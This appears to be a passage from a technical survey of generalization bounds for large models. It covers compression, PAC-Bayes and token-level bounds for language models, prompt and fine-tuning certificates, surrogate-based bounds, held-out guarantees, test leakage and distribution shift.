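The bounds that work for large models are of the kind that Wilson recommends, based on weights P(h), summing to at most 1, that someone fixes before seeing the data. These weights are called the *prior*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h satisfies

risk ≤ training error + Δ·√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. The proof is the union bound with unequal shares. We allow predictor h a probability of δ·P(h) of meeting a misleading sample, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. The training method can be anything, but nobody may adjust P after seeing the training data.

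A *compression bound* takes the prior from a code. If a fixed decoder can rebuild h from C bits, we can choose P so that

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C·ln 2 + 2·ln C.

The small second term accounts for marking where the code ends. In the first section, counting a million 16-bit parameters gave a bound of 9.6 for a network trained on 60,000 examples. If a file of 1,000 bytes could describe the trained network, the same calculation would bound the gap at about 0.22.

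In a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers predictors drawn at random from a distribution Q, KL(Q‖P) replaces ln(1/P(h)). The two are equal if Q always returns the same predictor, and a wider Q makes the KL term smaller. Suppose Q is the prior P restricted to a region of weight settings with total probability 1/1,000 under P. Then KL(Q‖P) is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however many weights the network has. A network that still fits the data after random changes to its weights can therefore have a small bound, but the bound applies to the randomly changed network. Extending it to the trained network reintroduces the two-sided failure that Nagarajan and Kolter proved.

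Encoding fitted noise also takes bits, so a bound of this kind cannot show that a model that interpolates noisy labels is consistent. This limitation matters less for pretraining, where the model leaves most of the noise unfitted.

Dziugaite (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained non-vacuous bounds for deep networks by choosing Q, the distribution over the network's weights, to minimise the bound itself. These networks had millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. Work from 2001 had obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with two hidden units.

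One further problem with language models is that the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, has no upper limit. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues solved this by *smoothing*, which mixes the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/V. For V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, the loss varies by at most 18.8 bits.

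The second problem is that the tokens in a text depend on one another, so they are not independent examples. Lotfi and colleagues used whole documents as examples instead, which made the number of examples, n, much smaller, so they had to compress GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, heavily. They trained only a short vector and used fixed random matrices to expand it into changes to the model's weights. The resulting model had a non-vacuous bound but often wrote ungrammatical text. When they trained the same architecture normally, it reached a loss of 4.35 bits per token on new text, but its bound of 70.76 bits was vacuous because uniform random guessing has a loss of only 15.62 bits.

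### From documents to tokens

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example. For a fixed model, the difference between the loss on a token and its expected value given the preceding text averages zero. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences without requiring independence. With up to 1.2 trillion tokens, ordinary compression to two bits per weight was enough to give non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

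The drawback is that the bound limits only the expected loss when the contexts in the evaluation text stay fixed and the next tokens are redrawn, so it does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because many contexts allow a wide choice of next tokens. They also found that an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. This is weak evidence, since the comparison covered only a few model sizes and any quantity that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly.

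Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by taking account of how much the loss varies. Their bound concerns a smoothed copy of the model with b bits per parameter:

loss of the copy ≤ training loss of the original + K·ln V + Σ·√K + √(2K) + quantisation gap.

Here K is about (N/D)·b·ln 2, for N parameters and D training tokens. Σ measures how far the losses depart from their expected values under the model's own predictions. The *quantisation gap* is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights, and √(2K) is the term added by smoothing.

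For a typical model with three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate that K is about 1/9 and the added terms total about 1.8 nats. The added terms are nearly as large as the training loss of about 2 nats, but the resulting bound of about 3.8 nats is well below the 11 nats for random guessing.

The bound has also been calculated for Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. Making the best use of a fixed computing budget takes about 20 training tokens per parameter at every model size, so K does not change with size if b, the number of bits per parameter, is fixed. With four bits, K·ln V and √(2K) together add about 2.0 nats to the bound at every size. The fitted formula for Σ falls from about 0.75 for 70 million parameters to 0.31 for 7 billion, which lowers the bound by only about 0.17 nats. The quantisation gap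 also shrinks. The bound on the gap therefore improves with scale, although its largest terms stay the same. Training on 200 tokens per parameter would help more, because K·ln V and √(2K) would then add about 0.3 nats instead of 2.0.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that K itself may fall with scale if the information in a model is measured differently. Suppose the training text is sent to someone who trains an identical model as the text arrives. The length of the message is the sum of the losses on each token just before the model trains on it. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the finished model gives an estimate of what the model has learnt. For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per parameter falls with scale, and would drop below four bits at around 20 billion parameters.

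This supports the idea that larger models contain less information per training token. It is not a strict guarantee, because a better code might send the text in fewer bits given the finished model, and the subtraction would then underestimate the information in the model. It also does not explain the shape of the training curve.

### Bounds for prompts and fine-tuning

A bound can be smaller if its complexity term covers only the changes made to an existing model. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, left the model unchanged and searched for a prompt that makes it detect hate speech. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text after a short description of the task. "Is this hate speech?" has a prior probability of about 1 in 36 million, which gives a complexity term of 17.4 nats. With 150 to 300 examples, this prompt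 had an error bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. The bound applies to the model and prompt that someone would use, but it is only slightly below the 50% error of random guessing.

Without the description of the task, the best prompt found had a complexity term of 44.5 nats and an error bound of 88.2%. A much longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, had a vacuous bound. Yet all the prompts had test errors between 10% and 15%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The large differences in the bounds came mostly from how probable the wording was and how many examples the search had used to test each prompt.

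Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, then trained a much more compressible student to imitate it. The student differs from the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, in only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each with five possible values. Its description takes at most 7,987 bits, or just under 1,000 bytes. The base model adds no bits because the prior can depend on it.

The bound guarantees an accuracy 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy is still 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. The bound does not cover the teacher, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The formula gives the largest gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy for mathematics, about 11 points, because the student for that subject has a long description and only 456,285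 prompts. For database queries, the student's description is slightly longer, but 2.5 million prompts reduce the gap to about 6 points.

Building the prior from the base model is also a weak point. The prior must not depend on the training prompts, so the base model must not have been trained on them. Many of these prompts came from public datasets older than Qwen3.5-4B, and people outside the company cannot easily check whether its training data included them.

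### Certifying a model through another one

Most of these bounds concern compressed models, but users normally want to know about the original. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, connect the two by measuring how often they disagree on fresh, unlabelled inputs. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. Hence

risk of the original ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

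An ordinary bound applies to the surrogate model's risk, and the unlabelled inputs give an upper limit on how much the surrogate and the original model disagree. The original model can have any architecture or training method.

An unmodified ResNet18, a standard image network, had a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10. A compressed surrogate gave an upper bound of 35.1% on that error, and a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28.1%. A norm-based bound for the same network was about 4 × 10²¹%. The tightest bound, 17.4%, came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so it relied partly on held-out data.

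Bounding a network's error through a compressed surrogate works poorly when the original network is much more accurate than the surrogate. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, 9.1 percentage points higher than the original's, so the two networks must disagree on at least 9.1% of images. The bound counts every disagreement as an error by the original, even where the original is right. Adding the disagreement to the surrogate's error therefore gives at least 24%, however much data we collect.

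In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) build a surrogate for GPT-2 Small by replacing the activity in one layer with an approximation from a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The surrogate can use only a selected pool of these features. GPT-2 Small and the autoencoder are both fixed before the evaluation, so the bound includes a complexity penalty only for the choice of pool.

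The pool contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a formula that greatly overestimates the number of possible pools when nearly every feature is included. Choosing which 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing which 177 to leave out. Counting the possible sets of 177 omitted features instead lowers their bound from 14.84 bits to about 9.3 without any new data.

The following bounds cover quite different objects, with the published value for GPT-2 Small in the last row.

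| What the bound covers | Bound | Measured | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small trained in compressed form | 12.12 bits per token | 10.53 | 15.62 |
| Smoothed three-bit copy of a typical language model | about 3.8 nats per token | about 2 (original's training loss) | about 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with an optimised prompt | 46.8% error | 11.2% | 50% |
| Unmodified ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 17.4% to 35.1% error | 5.84% | 90% |
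| GPT-2 Small with smoothed predictions | 14.84 bits per token | 7.37 (feature-restricted version) | 15.62 |

### Certifying, explaining and comparing

A bound that is too loose to certify a model can still help explain why it predicts well. When Lotfi and colleagues trained compressed models in 2023 on text with the tokens in each sequence shuffled, the bounds got worse, and the bound on how often the model's top choice was wrong became vacuous. Word order therefore contributes to what a compressed model can learn and apply to new text.

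Lotfi and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The best chain, which used one preceding token, had a bound of 10.5 bits. Chains that used more preceding tokens had larger bounds because they had to store many more counts. A quantised GPT-2 Small that could use up to 1,024 tokens had a bound of 7.6 bits, so simple statistics about neighbouring words cannot account for its guarantee.

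In another experiment, GPT-2 models were trained on number sequences that followed simple rules and on random ones. As the weights were rounded to fewer levels, the models forgot the random sequences much sooner than the rule-based ones. This helps explain how a compressed copy can have a better guarantee than the original. Compression can remove memorised details and leave more general patterns. But a bound for the copy does not explain why training found a compressible model.

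Bounds can be misleading for choosing between models. With parameters stored at two bits each, the LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had bounds of 4.28, 4.51 and 6.39 bits, although larger models generally had lower training losses. By a rough calculation, if smoothing limits the range of the loss to 18 bits, storing the parameters adds about 1.1 bits to the bound for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. This 2.5-bit difference comes from file size and outweighs the larger model's better fit.

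The bounds for the heavily compressed GPT-2 models from 2023 showed a slight opposite trend, falling from 12.12 bits at 124 million parameters to 12.01 at 849 million, with small ups and downs in between. Whether a larger model gets a better or worse bound therefore depends partly on the compression method. Gastpar and colleagues' impossibility results are also a reason for caution, since no measure can be accurate for every model and dataset.

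Comparing a model directly with its replacement is more reliable. Bazinet and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller language model, classified product reviews differently from their four-bit versions. In the best set-up for each model, the upper bound on disagreement was about 2%. Replacing either model with its four-bit version would therefore change its error rate by at most about two percentage points, even without a useful bound on the error rate itself.

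### Held-out data give tighter guarantees

A held-out set is usually a much better way to certify a finished model's average error. The model is fixed before we look at the set, so the Hoeffding calculation from the first section applies with no penalty for the number of parameters or bits. The last column below shows the result for the same experiments.

| Model | Published guarantee | Confidence | Guarantee from held-out data |
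|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 17.4% to 35.1% error | 99% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 Small with smoothed predictions | 14.84 bits per token | 95% | at most 7.7 bits |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with an optimised prompt | 46.8% error | 90% | 20% |
| Student trained by reinforcement learning | 6 to 11 points below measured accuracy | 95% | 2.4 points below |

For ResNet18, the calculation uses labels for the 9,000 pictures that Bazinet and colleagues set aside to measure disagreement. It assumes that the error on these pictures equals the test error. The labels were available because the pictures came from the CIFAR-10 training set. Their method is useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

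The sparse-feature bound for GPT-2 Small uses 70,000 fresh sequences. With the same sequences, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model would add only 0.08 bits to its measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the Hoeffding bound is tighter and defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises. But for a fixed model and fresh data, the number of parameters does not enter the calculation, so their bound does not explain why training avoided overfitting.

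The last two rows assume 150 held-out examples for the prompt and 4,096 for the student. In the reinforcement learning experiment, most of the prompts were not used in training, so some could have been held out with little effect on it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the penalty for description length disappears on fresh labelled prompts. Compression bounds are more useful when examples are so scarce that training needs all of them, although even the small hate-speech dataset was large enough for a held-out set to give a better guarantee.

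These guarantees depend on keeping the held-out set separate, and reusing it weakens them by an amount we can calculate. Suppose developers make 100 successive changes to a model and each time learn only whether the new version did better on the same 10,000 examples. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final model. A union bound over these models raises the margin from 1.4 to 6.0 percentage points. The margin would be larger if the developers learned the exact score each time.

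Leaked test data are harder to correct for. If a model answers 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 20% of the test, it scores 68%. A larger test with the same share of leaked questions would narrow the confidence interval, but the interval would still be centred near 68% instead of 60%. Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data can miss translations and rewordings. Writing new questions after training avoids this problem.

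### When new data differ from the training data

Every guarantee here also assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the data used to compute it, so a low loss on web text does not show that a model gives good medical advice. Finzi and colleagues point out that even on ordinary text, predicting the next token well may matter less than the quality of the text the model writes.

Fresh labelled data from the new setting can restore the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve cases, the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's measured accuracy. The new training provided no certified improvement in the other three.

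Fitted noise can do harm when the distribution changes, and an ordinary held-out set would not reveal that harm. In the signal-plus-junk example, the minimum-norm interpolator's risk is only 1.0015, although its junk weights have a squared length of about 100.

If the relation between signal and label stays the same, the excess risk under a new distribution with mean-zero inputs is exactly

(ŵ − β)′ S (ŵ − β),

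where S is the covariance matrix of the new inputs. Doubling the variance of every junk feature raises the junk weights' contribution from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which is harmless. But if the new inputs have a variance of just 0.01 in the direction of the junk weights, the excess risk rises by about 1 and the risk doubles. Ridge regression on the signal features alone would not be affected, because it gives the junk features no weight.

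In a more natural change, some new inputs repeat training inputs. The interpolator's expected squared error on those inputs is 2, as in Bartlett and Long's repeating distribution. If 10% of new inputs are repeats, the risk rises from 1.0 to 1.1.

An adversary can do much more damage by choosing the direction of the change. A perturbation of length ε can change a linear prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector, which is 10.2 for the interpolator and 2.2 for the true weights. With ε = 0.1, about 1% of the length of a typical input, the adversary can change the interpolator's prediction by 1.02, as much as the typical label noise. If the noise is Gaussian and the adversary always pushes the prediction away from the label, the interpolator's risk rises to 3.7. The same attack raises the risk of the true weights only from 1 to 1.4.

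When overfitting is benign in this model, more data make the minimum-norm interpolator more vulnerable to attacks. Overfitting is benign only if the total junk variance λ grows more slowly than n, and the squared length of the junk weights, about σ²n/λ, then grows without limit. The ordinary risk tends to σ², while the risk under attacks of any fixed size goes to infinity. Benign overfitting and robustness are therefore incompatible for this interpolator in this model, but we can't infer from this how vulnerable a fine-tuned language model would be.

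Stopping short of interpolation makes a model less vulnerable to attack, with only a small increase in ordinary risk. In the earlier example, the explicit ridge penalty of 900 lowers the risk under attack from 3.7 to about 1.5, while raising the ordinary risk from 1.002 to 1.042.
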